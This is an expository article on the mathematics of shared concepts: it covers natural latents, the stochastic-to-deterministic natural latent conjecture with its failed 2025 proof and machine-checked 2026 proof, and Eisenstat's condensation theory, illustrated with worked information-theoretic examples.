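The theorem describes agents with definite probabilities for everything they consider, but people contradict themselves and have no opinion about many things. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* explains Wentworth's defence, which is that Bayesian models can be useful even for something as simple as the bacterium E. coli. E. coli surely doesn't reason about causes, but evolution has fitted its behaviour to the conditions its ancestors met. The post considers alternatives, including simple control systems and Richard Ngo's proposal to use fuzzy truth-values, and finds no serious rival to probability.

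Readers suggested other frameworks, such as infra-Bayesianism, which represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of probability distributions. This makes it possible to prove results about learning even when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Such an agent has no single distribution for Alice to agree with, so the theorem would need a different first premise.

For some purposes, the mathematics doesn't require a Bayesian agent. A researcher can show a network many examples from an environment, record its activations, and treat the frequencies of observables and activations as probabilities. If some activations mediate between X1 and X2 under those frequencies, they determine every redundant latent, however the network arrived at them. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* similarly proposes defining both agents' latents by one true distribution of the environment, which avoids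 assuming that real minds contain probabilities. But nobody observes the whole distribution, so the researcher has to estimate it.

### Learning the word "apple"

A parent points at a cow and says "cow", and a toddler then points at another cow and says "cow?" To do this, the child has to pick out the right category from very few examples.

Suppose a child sees a scene as a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible scenes, and a category could include or exclude each of them, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible categories. Any given scene belongs to half of these categories, so when an adult labels one scene as containing an apple, the child can rule out only half of them. The child would need 2^1,000,000 labelled scenes to be sure what "apple" means.

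Now suppose the child has already sorted the world into 10,000 kinds of thing, each of which appears independently in one scene out of a hundred. After the child hears "apple" in one scene, about 100 wrong candidates remain. After two scenes, about one remains, and after three there is a 1% chance that any do. So a few examples are enough if the child has done nearly all the narrowing of possible meanings before hearing the word.

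Research on children is consistent with this but suggests that learning is not always easy. In *What does it take to learn a word?*, Samuelson and McMurray call vocabulary learning "deceptively hard" and describe growing agreement that it relies on general mental processes instead of special knowledge about language. In *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning*, Yuile, Kueser and colleagues report that toddlers remember a new object's name better when they know more about its category.

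The argument doesn't establish what narrows the possible meanings. One critic of the semantics post argued that the number of possible meanings could be immense, as long as parent and child consider the same ones likely. For example, someone from Earth who hears "the moon" knows which moon another person from Earth means, although the galaxy has a great many. Wentworth accepted the basic point. Only the meanings that a child considers likely from the start have to be few.

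Some of that narrowing comes from how the learner is built. Even before it sees any data, a network with a trillion adjustable 64-bit numbers is limited to at most 2^64,000,000,000,000 categories, a tiny fraction of all possible categories. Parents and children have similar brains, which may explain much of their agreement. Machines are built differently from human brains, so people's success in communicating with each other is only weak evidence that a human and a machine would agree.

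Natural latents offer an explanation that doesn't depend on similar brains. If the general properties of apples are a natural latent between large groups of apples, as Wentworth and Lorell propose for dogs, a child could form the category from experience and later attach a word to it. The theorem would then explain why the parent's category matches the child's, if its premises hold for both of them.

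*Towards a less bullshit model of semantics* extends the idea to other words with an informal sketch of a moving teacup. The cup's shape is the same at every moment, so any moment reveals it. The cup's path can be recovered from the motion of any one of its particles, at least by someone who already knows the shape. The shape is therefore a plausible natural latent over moments, and the path is a plausible natural latent over particles. A noun such as "teacup" could refer to a cluster of similar shapes, and a verb phrase such as "free fall" to a cluster of similar paths. By the post's own account, the sketch has large gaps, including the choice of features for clustering shapes.

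### Concepts that outlive a theory

The same theorem applies to scientific theories, with the old theory in Alice's place and the new one in Bob's. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory has latents that explain all the interactions between them, then the new latents must determine every natural latent the old theory had for those parts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in theories nobody has thought of yet. They mention that general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity under suitable conditions, but don't work through a historical case.

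In Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, Mars and Jupiter each travel around an epicycle in step with the sun, so that the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the earth to the sun's average position. An astronomer could work out this direction from a long record of either planet. It is redundant between the two records, so any theory that explains why they are related has to contain it. Copernicus's theory drops these epicycles but still contains the direction, because there it depends on the earth's own motion around the sun. The theorem applies to the information in a concept, which can survive even when scientists turn out to have been wrong about what the concept describes.

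The theorem fits Newton's case less well because Newton's theory and general relativity don't make exactly the same predictions. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. Rival theories usually differ somewhere, and scientists often use those differences to choose between them. So the theorem applies directly only where the old theory was exactly right, and elsewhere the problem of the two agents and the channel remains.

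One reader doubted that this example revealed a defect. A paper reporting a single experiment can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain. Researchers who read it may be right to change their concepts, even though the paper contains very little information compared with a brain. He thought the problem might be measuring closeness by divergence in bits, and suggested counting two models as close if they recommend similar actions.

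## How similar is similar enough: the approximation problem

Exact natural latents are rare and fragile. A theory for real observations therefore needs conditions that hold within some error, and theorems in which small errors in the premises produce only small errors in the conclusion.

Wentworth and Lorell measure every error as a divergence between the actual distribution and the one that would result if the condition held exactly. The mediation error I(X1;X2|Λ) and the redundancy error H(Λ|X) are both such divergences. With this measure, when a proof combines several approximate conditions, the error of its conclusion is at most the sum of the errors introduced at each step.

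A small error in bits, H(Λ|X), also guarantees that some function of X equals Λ with high probability, which a footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves as an open question. The best guess of Λ from X is wrong with probability at most H(Λ|X)/2, so an error of 0.06 bits allows at most 3% wrong guesses. However, a high probability of guessing correctly doesn't guarantee a small H(Λ|X). Suppose Λ is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a string of a million random bits, and X is independent of Λ. Always guessing zero is right 99% of the time, but H(Λ|X) is about 10,000 bits.

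### When one observable is as good as two

The strict definition requires each observable to nearly determine the latent, which is often too demanding. A reader of one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person gets goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror provides almost no information about the skin. The mirror doesn't show the exact temperature, but someone who has seen it learns almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin, and vice versa.

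The temperature here is a stochastic natural latent, which is a latent for which three quantities are small:

- I(X1;X2|Λ), the information the observables still share once the latent is known
- I(Λ;X1|X2), what X1 adds about the latent for someone who already knows X2
- I(Λ;X2|X1), what X2 adds for someone who already knows X1

The deterministic version keeps the mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ), and replaces the other two with H(Λ|X2) and H(Λ|X1). Once one observable is known, the other can't give more information about the latent than the uncertainty that remains. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one, and its errors are no larger under the stochastic definition.

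The difference is large for a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. One batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and both together give 4.9, so each of the redundancy errors is about 0.5 bits. The deterministic errors are infinite, because no finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly. Longer batches don't reduce the redundancy errors, because doubling the data always narrows the estimate by a factor of about √2, which adds half a bit of information. But as the batches get longer, that half bit becomes a smaller fraction of the information they share.

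The looser definition does not pick out a unique latent. The strict definition excludes the bias combined with rainfall in Honolulu, but under the looser one this combination passes all three tests just as well as the bias alone does. According to Wentworth and Lorell, any two stochastic natural latents over the same observables provide nearly the same information about them, but each may also contain its own noise, so neither necessarily determines the other.

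Even this weaker result requires the two latents to be independent given the observables, an extra assumption that *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* states explicitly. Without it, the result can fail. Suppose Alice's latent includes a private coin flip, and Bob's latent records whether that flip matches one particular bit of the observables. Bob's latent is pure noise on its own, so it passes the redundancy tests trivially, but combined with Alice's flip it reveals the bit. Wentworth and Lorell exclude such cases by resampling, replacing a latent with a fresh random draw from its distribution given the observables. The new latent has the same relationship to the observables as the old one, but is connected to other variables only through them.

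### A $500 conjecture

Noise specific to one mind is no use for communication, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted a way to remove it. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists with errors of at most ε, then a deterministic one exists over the same observables with errors of roughly ε (two or three times ε would have been good enough).

In the exact case, a stochastic latent is easy to turn into a deterministic one, because it is just a deterministic latent plus irrelevant noise that can be deleted. In the bathroom example, the natural candidate for the deterministic latent is whether the air is cold enough to fog the mirror. That works only if goose pimples begin at about the same temperature.

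The conjecture also had a practical use. Researchers can find stochastic natural latents in a dataset by searching for three variables where conditioning on any one makes the other two nearly independent. If the conjecture is true, any such triple indicates that some definite feature can be nearly recovered from either observable, and the uniqueness theorem applies to that feature.

### The 2025 proof and its flaw

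Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that August, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. In the bathroom example, it works like this:

1. Look at the mirror and draw a temperature at random from those that are plausible given its state. Use this draw as the new latent. The skin now adds exactly nothing about the latent to what the mirror shows, so one redundancy error is zero.
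2. Adjust the latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge all values of the latent that imply the same probabilities for the mirror. The proof's algebra shows that, after the first two steps, the merged latent is a function of an observable.

The first step depends on a theorem from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to the theorem, if both redundancy errors are at most ε, resampling the latent from one observable reduces one error to zero and leaves the other at most 9ε.

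The argument for the 9 is geometric. Replacing the latent with a blank most of the time reduces all the errors in the same proportion, so it seems enough to prove the theorem for extremely small errors. When two distributions are nearly equal, the divergence between them behaves like a squared distance. Three steps, each of length at most √ε, connect the two distributions that the theorem compares. The distance between them is therefore at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

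Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood tried to understand the proof and improve its constant, and after about 20 hours they found that the approximation was invalid. Showing more blanks shrinks the probabilities along with the differences between them. If two distributions give an event probabilities of 2% and 1%, diluting them with blanks might reduce those to 0.002% and 0.001%. The difference is now tiny, but the first probability is still twice the second, and the divergence depends on that ratio.

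They also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and further work with Lorell showed that it could grow by any factor. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had blamed rounding errors. Gillen at first blamed them too and spent a day looking for the fault in his code. Repeating the calculation with software that can use any number of digits ruled out rounding errors. After checking, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that this was a fatal flaw for a large part of their theory.

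The counterexamples showed that resampling can fail but didn't disprove the conjecture, since a good deterministic latent might exist that resampling doesn't lead to.

### Another way to measure error

One response was to question the measure of error. The divergence D(P‖Q) weights each event by its probability under P, so an event that is rare under P gets little weight, even if it is common under Q. Resampling changes these weights, so an event that contributed little to the error before can then account for most of it.

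At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the theorem that avoids this, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

Suppose someone picks P or Q by flipping a coin and draws one outcome from it. JS is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about which distribution it came from. The square root of JS is a true distance, so going from P to Q through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly, and the geometric argument is valid without approximations. If all three errors of the original latent are at most ε, resampling reduces one redundancy error to zero and keeps the other two errors at or below 9ε, the same factor of 9 as before.

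The repair covers only the resampling step, and the new measure has a drawback because JS can never exceed 1 bit. If X1 and X2 are identical strings of a million random bits and the latent is a constant, the ordinary mediation error is a million bits, but the JS error is just under 1. For identical strings of 20 random bits, the ordinary error is 20 bits and the JS error is again just under 1. A theory meant to show how much of a concept one mind is missing can't easily do so without distinguishing these cases.

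One reader objected to choosing a measure for its symmetry, arguing that D(P‖Q) is asymmetric because it measures the loss from using a false distribution Q when P is true. Another replied that the theory needs to measure this loss, because minds should prefer models that predict and compress efficiently. Wentworth and Lorell also considered ignoring the latent and counting only errors in predictions about the observables. Gillen and Harwood pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial, because they place no restriction on the observables alone. Lorell wrote that he and Wentworth wanted a more solid justification for whichever measure they used.

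### Copies, constants and a noisy bit

Gillen and Harwood kept the original measure and tried to prove the conjecture in simple cases. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* starts with two deterministic latents that are always available, a constant and a copy of one observable. The constant's only error is I(X1;X2), and the only error of a copy of X1 is H(X1|X2). So the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1).

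A simple example shows how much better a stochastic latent can do. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a report of it that is wrong 11% of the time. The two share 0.5 bits of information, and each leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the other. The table compares a constant and a copy with a "noisy vote", which matches the two bits 95% of the time when they agree and is a fresh coin flip when they don't.

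| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The noisy vote, by the stochastic definition | 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.275 |

No function of the two bits has a total below 0.5, so the best deterministic latent is about 1.82 times as bad as the noisy vote. Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), found that this is the largest ratio for any pair of evenly balanced bits. They almost proved it, showing that their stochastic latent was the best in its neighbourhood but not that it was the best overall. When the bits disagree more than a quarter of the time, the stochastic latent loses its advantage, and a constant does as well as any latent they could find. A long search over observables with three values each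 produced ratios of about 1.79, although the search often got stuck in poor solutions.

The ratio exceeds 1 because a random latent can balance the errors in ways that a function of the observables can't. All three errors depend on how much information the latent gives about X1, about X2 and about the pair. A function that matched the noisy vote on all three amounts would have the same errors, even under the deterministic definition. The noisy vote gives 0.53 bits about each observable and 0.64 bits about the pair. But the observables are two bits with four joint outcomes, which a function can group in only 15 ways, and none of these groupings gives those values.

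Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that no stochastic latent can do much better than the best of the copies and constants. A reader pointed out that this fails for larger observables. Suppose X1 and X2 are strings of 200 random bits that agree on the first 100 and are unrelated on the rest. The first 100 bits are an exact natural latent, whereas a constant or a copy has an error of 100 bits. A general proof has to cover latents that copy part of an observable and ignore the rest.

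### The machine-checked proof of 2026

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It establishes that there is one constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)].

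The constant doesn't depend on how many values the observables can take. Lorell's first value for it was 1,771, which readers working with language models soon lowered to 698 and then to 96. A calculation shows that it can't be less than about 1.948, a little above the 1.82 from pairs of bits. One reader, relying mainly on GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. The extension covers latents recoverable from any single observable, latents that require all observables but one, and every case in between.

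The theorem restores uniqueness approximately. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the observables, and each has a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits and some private noise. With C = 96, there is a function Γ with a total error of at most 0.096 bits. Each of their latents mediates almost perfectly, and any mediator determines any redundant latent, so each of them can infer Γ from their own latent with at most about 0.1 bits of uncertainty. They therefore share a concept that accounts for almost all the information the observables have in common.

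For larger errors, the constant C matters a great deal. A constant latent always has a total error of I(X1;X2), so the theorem provides new information only if C times the stochastic error is less than that. The two batches of 1,000 coin flips share 3.9 bits, and the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, which is useless because a constant latent already achieves 3.9. But recording which of ten equal ranges contains the first batch's share of heads gives a deterministic latent with a total error of about 1.44 bits. If C were 2, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 2 bits, about half the error of a constant latent.

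### Why the theorem adds up the errors

The inequality limits only the total, so Γ might be easier to recover than Λ but explain less. One reader wanted a stronger result, in which the mediation error doesn't rise and the deterministic redundancy errors are at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic ones. The language model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample using the same kind of noisy bit.

In the example of the flip and its unreliable report, suppose Λ shows X1 one time in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.5 bits, or 0.495 bits. One redundancy error is zero. The other is 0.005 bits, because X2 leaves half a bit of uncertainty about X1 and Λ removes it only 1% of the time.

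A constant has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which is slightly too high, so Γ has to distinguish at least some of the four outcomes. These outcomes can be arranged in a ring so that neighbours have the same X1 or the same X2. Dividing the ring into two or more groups cuts it in at least two places. Each cut separates two outcomes that can't be told apart from the bit they share, and adds 0.25 bits to the redundancy errors. These errors therefore total at least 0.5 bits, a hundred times those of Λ. If Λ showed X1 one time in a million, the factor would be a million.

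The counterexample works only if no increase in mediation error is allowed. If Γ may leave an extra 0.01 bits unexplained, a constant qualifies whenever Λ shows X1 no more than 2% of the time, and the factor in this family of examples never exceeds 50. The original example also doesn't undermine Lorell's theorem, because the totals for Λ and the constant are almost identical, at about 0.5 bits each.

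### A proof without an explanation

Lorell said the proof was unfit to write out in prose and published only the Lean version. Because Lean checked the proof, nobody needs to follow it to know that the theorem is true, but someone does have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. An unusually good check was available here because another researcher had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture without AI, and with a little extra code Lorell's proof established that version too. Such checks matter because a verified proof may not cover the intended case. After the computer had verified the extension to many observables, its author noticed that the proof covered only latents recoverable from all observables but one, and he then had to prove the case he had intended.

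The proof doesn't explain why the theorem holds. A reader asked whether the problem was so hard because a theory that would make the proof short was missing, or because the conjecture itself was unnatural. Lorell had no idea, and hoped that a simpler proof would reveal the answer. The size of the constant suggests that there is more to find. If the true value is near 2, an argument that yields 96 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem holds. The failed 2025 proof was more informative here because it described a way to turn a noisy latent into a clean one, even though the first step could go badly wrong.

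Lorell would also like a proof that constructs Γ. For small observables, a computer can try every function. Two observables with three values each have nine joint outcomes, and there are 21,147 ways to group them. With four values each, there are about 10 billion ways, and for data as large as two patches of a photograph, the search is infeasible. A researcher who finds a nearly perfect stochastic latent in such data now knows that a definite feature lies behind it, but still has to find that feature.

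## Condensation: many concepts, each with its own scope

Many sets of observables have no natural latent even though their members have a lot in common. In one example, all three patches of a photograph showed a bicycle, but only two also showed a wall. Such a set is simpler to describe with two latents, one for the bicycle in all three patches and one for the wall in only two.

Sam Eisenstat developed this idea into a theory called condensation, published in 2025. It defines a concept as a latent together with its scope, the set of observables the latent is about. The theory scores different ways of dividing information into such concepts. Eisenstat proved that two people whose divisions score well enough must have closely related concepts.

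### Notebooks at an information desk

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, explains it with a story about an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a fixed list. The clerks don't know any answers, but they can follow written instructions perfectly, and they have a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook has tags showing which questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches, regardless of how much shelf space the notebooks take up or how much thinking the clerk has to do.

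For example, suppose visitors may ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, both of which use differential equations. A notebook on either subject would run to 100 pages, 40 of which explain differential equations, so the clerk needs 200 pages for a visitor who asks about both. If the clerk moves the shared 40 pages into a third notebook with both tags, that visitor's questions need only 160 pages, and a visitor who asks about only one subject still needs 100.

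Separating out the 40 shared pages produces a saving only if visitors ask several questions at once. If everyone asked a single question, repeating those pages would do no harm.

Putting all 160 pages in one notebook would be just as good for visitors who ask about both subjects, but worse for everyone else. Ordinary data compression has the same drawback, because it minimises the total length of a file, and people usually have to decompress the whole file before they can read any of it. According to Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026), the advantage of condensed information is "local relevance", which means a small part of the record is enough to answer a typical question. For example, the minus sign at the front of a written number is enough to show that the number is negative, whereas judging the mood of a party means putting together many small cues.

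### Latents and their scores

Eisenstat's own version replaces the questions with random variables X1, X2 and so on, which he calls "given variables". They correspond to the observables of the other theories, although an agent need not observe them directly. The notebooks become latents and the tags become scopes. Three observables have seven possible scopes: three single observables, three pairs and the full set. Each scope S has one latent, Λ(S), but most of these latents may be constants that carry no information.

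A collection of latents counts as a latent variable model only if the latents whose scopes include an observable together determine it. For repeated flips of a coin with unknown bias, for example, one latent about all the flips could record the bias, and a separate latent for each flip could record how it landed. Natural latents cover only the shared part of this model, not the outcomes of individual flips.

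The simple score of a set of questions A adds up the entropies of the latents that a clerk would have to fetch:

simple score of A = Σ H(Λ(S)), over every scope S that overlaps A.

This overcharges for some latents. A clerk who fetches a notebook on fluid mechanics always fetches the one on differential equations too, so the first can assume everything in the second. The conditioned score allows for this by counting only what each latent adds to the latents with wider scopes:

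conditioned score of A = Σ H(Λ(S) | every latent whose scope contains S and more).

Neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, H(XA), where XA stands for all the observables in A. The argument has three steps.

1. List the fetched latents so that each comes after all those whose scopes contain its own. Their joint entropy is the sum of what each one adds to the latents before it in the list.
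2. If a scope overlaps A, so does any wider scope that contains it. Everything that the conditioned score takes as known about a latent therefore comes earlier in the list. The list may include other earlier latents as well, and knowing more can't increase entropy, so the conditioned score is at least the joint entropy of the fetched latents.
3. The fetched latents determine the answers, so their joint entropy is at least H(XA).

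The simple score is never lower than the conditioned one, so the limit applies to it too.

### Three words on one topic

A small example shows what scores well. A fair coin picks one of two topics, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen independently and with equal probability, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The data contain 4 bits of entropy, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word within it. A single word has 2 bits because it also reveals the topic, and two words together have 3 because they share a topic.

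The table shows the cost in bits of answering different questions under four filing systems.

| Filing system | Any one word | Words 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole under its own scope | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent about all three words | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic filed under all three words, private bits filed separately | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
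| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Storing each word whole repeats the topic, so the clerk reads it two or three times to answer a question about several words. Putting everything in one latent avoids the repetition but makes the clerk read about all three words to answer a question about one. Only the third system keeps the clerk's reading to the minimum possible for every question.

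In the last system, the topic is a good concept with the wrong scope. It isn't filed under word 1, so the latent for word 1 has to contain the whole word, including a second copy of the topic. The clerk then reads both copies whenever someone asks about word 1 together with another word. The score therefore depends on where information is filed as well as what it is.

The two scores are equal in this example because the private bits are independent of the topic. Suppose there were four equally likely tools but still two animals. The private latent could give the word's place in its topic's list. Stating that place takes 1.5 bits on average if the topic is known and 1.81 if it isn't, because places three and four occur only for tools. Adding one bit for the topic gives a single word a simple score of 2.81 bits and a conditioned score of 2.5, which equals the word's entropy.

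### When a perfect condensation exists

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if the conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every possible set of questions. A perfect condensation is the best one regardless of which questions are common, since no other condensation has a lower score for any set of them. Agents with different interests would therefore still have reason to organize information in the same way.

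We can find the conditions for perfection by dividing the excess cost into two parts, neither of which can be negative. One part is the information in the fetched latents that the answers don't reveal. The other is the amount by which the conditioned score exceeds the joint entropy of those latents, which is positive if the latents are related in ways that the wider ones don't explain. For both parts to be zero for every question, the model must meet two conditions:

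- Each latent is a function of any single observable in its scope.
- Given all the latents with wider scopes that contain its own, a latent is independent of every other latent except those with narrower scopes inside its own.

The first is a form of redundancy, and the second is a form of mediation. In the two-topic example, any one word reveals the topic, and the private bits are independent once the topic is known.

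Real data usually fail the first condition to some degree. Suppose a coin lands on heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with each bias equally likely. Encoding the bias as a latent takes 1 bit, and encoding each flip given the bias takes another 0.47. A question about one flip therefore takes 1.47 bits, 0.47 more than the flip's entropy of 1 bit, because a single flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bias. For a question about ten flips, the excess is only about 0.003 bits. If each observable were a batch of ten flips, no question would have a larger excess than that. Grouping observations can greatly improve the fit, as it can with natural latents.

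Some sets of variables have no perfect condensation for a different reason. One example is the state of a hall light and the positions of its two switches, one at each end of the hall. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, so its state is the exclusive-or of the switch positions. If the switches are independent and each is equally likely to be up or down, any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. Any one variable has an entropy of 1 bit, any two have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and all three also have a joint entropy of 2 bits.

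Perfection would fix exactly how many bits each latent adds to the wider ones. Number the variables 1 to 3.

1. All seven latents together must add up to 2 bits. So must the six that overlap variables 1 and 2. The only latent left out of the second total is the one about variable 3 alone, so it adds nothing. By symmetry, neither do the latents about 1 alone and 2 alone.
2. The latents that overlap variable 1 must add up to 1 bit. The rest must therefore account for the other bit, and the only one of them that isn't empty is the latent about variables 2 and 3. It adds 1 bit, and by symmetry so does the latent for each of the other pairs.
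3. The three pairs already contribute 3 bits, but the total must be 2. The latent about all three variables would have to add minus 1 bit.

The required entropies are therefore 1, 1, 1 and minus 1, and entropy can't be negative. For three variables, the amount required of the widest latent is always

I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|X3).

Information theorists call this the interaction information. For the words it is 1 bit, because words 1 and 2 share the topic and knowing word 3 removes that connection. For the hall light it is minus 1 bit, because the switches are unrelated until someone sees the light. Demski identifies negative interaction information as the basic reason that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. It also arises in everyday situations. A car's battery and fuel pump fail independently, but if the car won't start and the battery is fine, the pump is more likely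 to have failed. If each works half the time and the car starts only when both work, the widest latent would need an entropy of about minus 0.19 bits.

When no perfect condensation exists, the best filing system depends on which questions people ask. Someone who stores the three hall-light variables separately uses 1 bit more than necessary when asked for all three together, and nothing extra otherwise. Someone else could store each switch in its own latent about that switch and the light, and would use an extra bit only when asked about the light alone. Both systems use as few bits as possible for six of the seven possible sets of questions, but the first has no shared concepts and the second has two, so the theory gives these people no reason to agree.

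### Why good condensations agree

When a set of observables has more than one perfect condensation, Eisenstat's exact agreement theorem relates the latents of any two. For any scope, all the latents in one condensation with that scope or one containing it together determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa.

Like the theorems about natural latents, the proof relies on the principle that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the three words, and Alice has a latent for the topic.

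1. Each word alone determines Alice's topic.
2. In Bob's model, words 1 and 2 are independent given all of his latents that are about both. Those latents are therefore a mediator between the two words, and they determine Alice's topic.
3. Word 3 also determines Alice's topic. In Bob's model, word 3 is connected to his latents about both words 1 and 2 only through his latent about all three words. That latent is therefore a mediator too, so it determines Alice's topic.

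Swapping the two people's roles proves the reverse. The proof for a wider scope takes one more step for each additional observable. Each direction uses the redundancy of one person's latents and the mediation of the other's, so part of the result still holds if only one person has condensed the data perfectly.

The theorem compares collections of latents because individual latents with narrow scope can differ between two people. To distinguish the two words in each topic, Alice might record whether word 1 is one of "cat" and "hammer", while Bob records whether it is one of "cat" and "saw". If Alice's answer is yes, the word may be "cat" or "hammer", so her answer alone doesn't determine Bob's. But anyone who also knows the topic can work out either answer from the other, so Alice's answer and the topic together carry the same information as Bob's answer and the topic. The latent about all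 the observables has no broader latent to combine with, so Alice's and Bob's versions of it must match on their own.

The theorem guarantees that the whole stack of information, from the particular to the general, is the same for Alice and Bob. This is a weaker kind of agreement than sharing every concept one by one. For example, if Alice has the concept "poodle" and Bob describes poodles by how they differ from other dogs, his description might mean nothing without the concept "dog".

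For imperfect condensations, the errors add up. Let r1, r2 and r3 be the uncertainty that each word leaves about Alice's topic, and let m1 and m2 be the information that Bob's mediators fail to explain in steps 2 and 3. The same argument then gives

H(Alice's topic | Bob's latent about all three words) ≤ r1 + r2 + r3 + m1 + m2.

If each error is 0.01 bits, at most 0.05 bits of Alice's topic are missing from Bob's latent. But a scope of 1,000 observables would involve 1,999 such errors, so the bound might be useless.

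Eisenstat's approximate theorem is more flexible because it lets one choose groups of observables instead of single ones. For 1,000 rolls of a die, the two groups could again be the first 500 rolls and the last 500, which leaves only three errors in the bound. But the conclusion is then about all of Bob's latents whose scopes overlap both halves, which may include a latent about nothing but rolls 500 and 501. In effect, the theorem allows for some of the information in one person's concept being in neighbouring concepts in the other person's model. The result's usefulness depends on finding groups that are informative enough to keep the errors small without including too many neighbouring concepts.

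### Natural latents as a special case

Jeremy Gillen and a colleague, Chiang, worked out the relationship between the two theories in March 2026. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, file the natural latent under all the observables, file a copy of each observable under its own scope, and leave every other latent empty. The conditioned score of a set of questions A is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi | Λ), over the observables Xi in A.

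If the mediation error is at most ε, the sum is at most H(XA|Λ) + ε, so the score is at most ε above the joint entropy of Λ and XA. If the redundancy error is also at most ε, that joint entropy is at most ε above the entropy of XA, so the score is within 2ε of its lowest possible value.

In the field of tulips and sunflowers, the observables are a plant's height and colour. The species takes 1 bit, and each measurement's exact band within the species takes another 2.32 bits. Retrieving the height therefore takes 3.32 bits and retrieving both measurements takes 5.64 bits, which exactly equals the entropy in each case. The condensation is perfect because the species is an exact natural latent.

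The uniqueness of natural latents is therefore a case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. If two latents satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's conditions exactly, each produces a perfect condensation with a single shared latent at the top. The top latents of two perfect condensations determine each other, so the two natural latents do too.

A single good condensation contains many natural latents. For any set of observables, the collection of all latents about at least two of them approximately mediates between the observables. This collection is also weakly redundant, meaning that it can be approximately recovered from all the observables but one. If nearly everything that members of the set share belongs to latents about the whole set, those latents are also strongly redundant, meaning that they can nearly be recovered from any single observable.

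In the bicycle and wall example, a condensation assigns the bicycle's colour to all three patches, the wall's colour to the first two, and any remaining details to individual patches. If each patch reveals the colours it shows and the details are otherwise unrelated, this condensation is perfect, even though the three patches have no natural latent. The two colours together satisfy the weak condition over all three patches because, whichever patch is left out, the other two show both colours between them. They satisfy the strong condition over the first two patches alone.

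Because each concept has its own scope, condensation is better suited to a mind with thousands of overlapping concepts. But it keeps the most restrictive requirement, that each concept in a perfect condensation be recoverable from any one observable in its scope.

### Condensing a single file

Eisenstat's 2025 theory deals with probabilities, although the notebooks in Demski's story contain particular text. A version for particular data would replace entropy with the length of a computer program, so nobody would have to choose a probability distribution first. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* sketches one. A main program can look up items in a list of strings, and it must output all the data, with each piece labelled by its location. The score for a set of questions is the total length of the strings left after deleting as many as possible while the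 program still answers those questions correctly.

Gillen's example is a picture of two red squares on a black background. The program should contain one string for the concept of a red square, one for each of the two particular squares, one for the background colour, and a main string that combines them. By his estimate, producing all the pixels of one square takes three strings, which is close to the minimum. Producing a single pixel of that square takes the same three strings, far more than its colour requires. One pixel contains very little information about the square it belongs to, so a concept that is useful for large questions can be wasteful for small ones.

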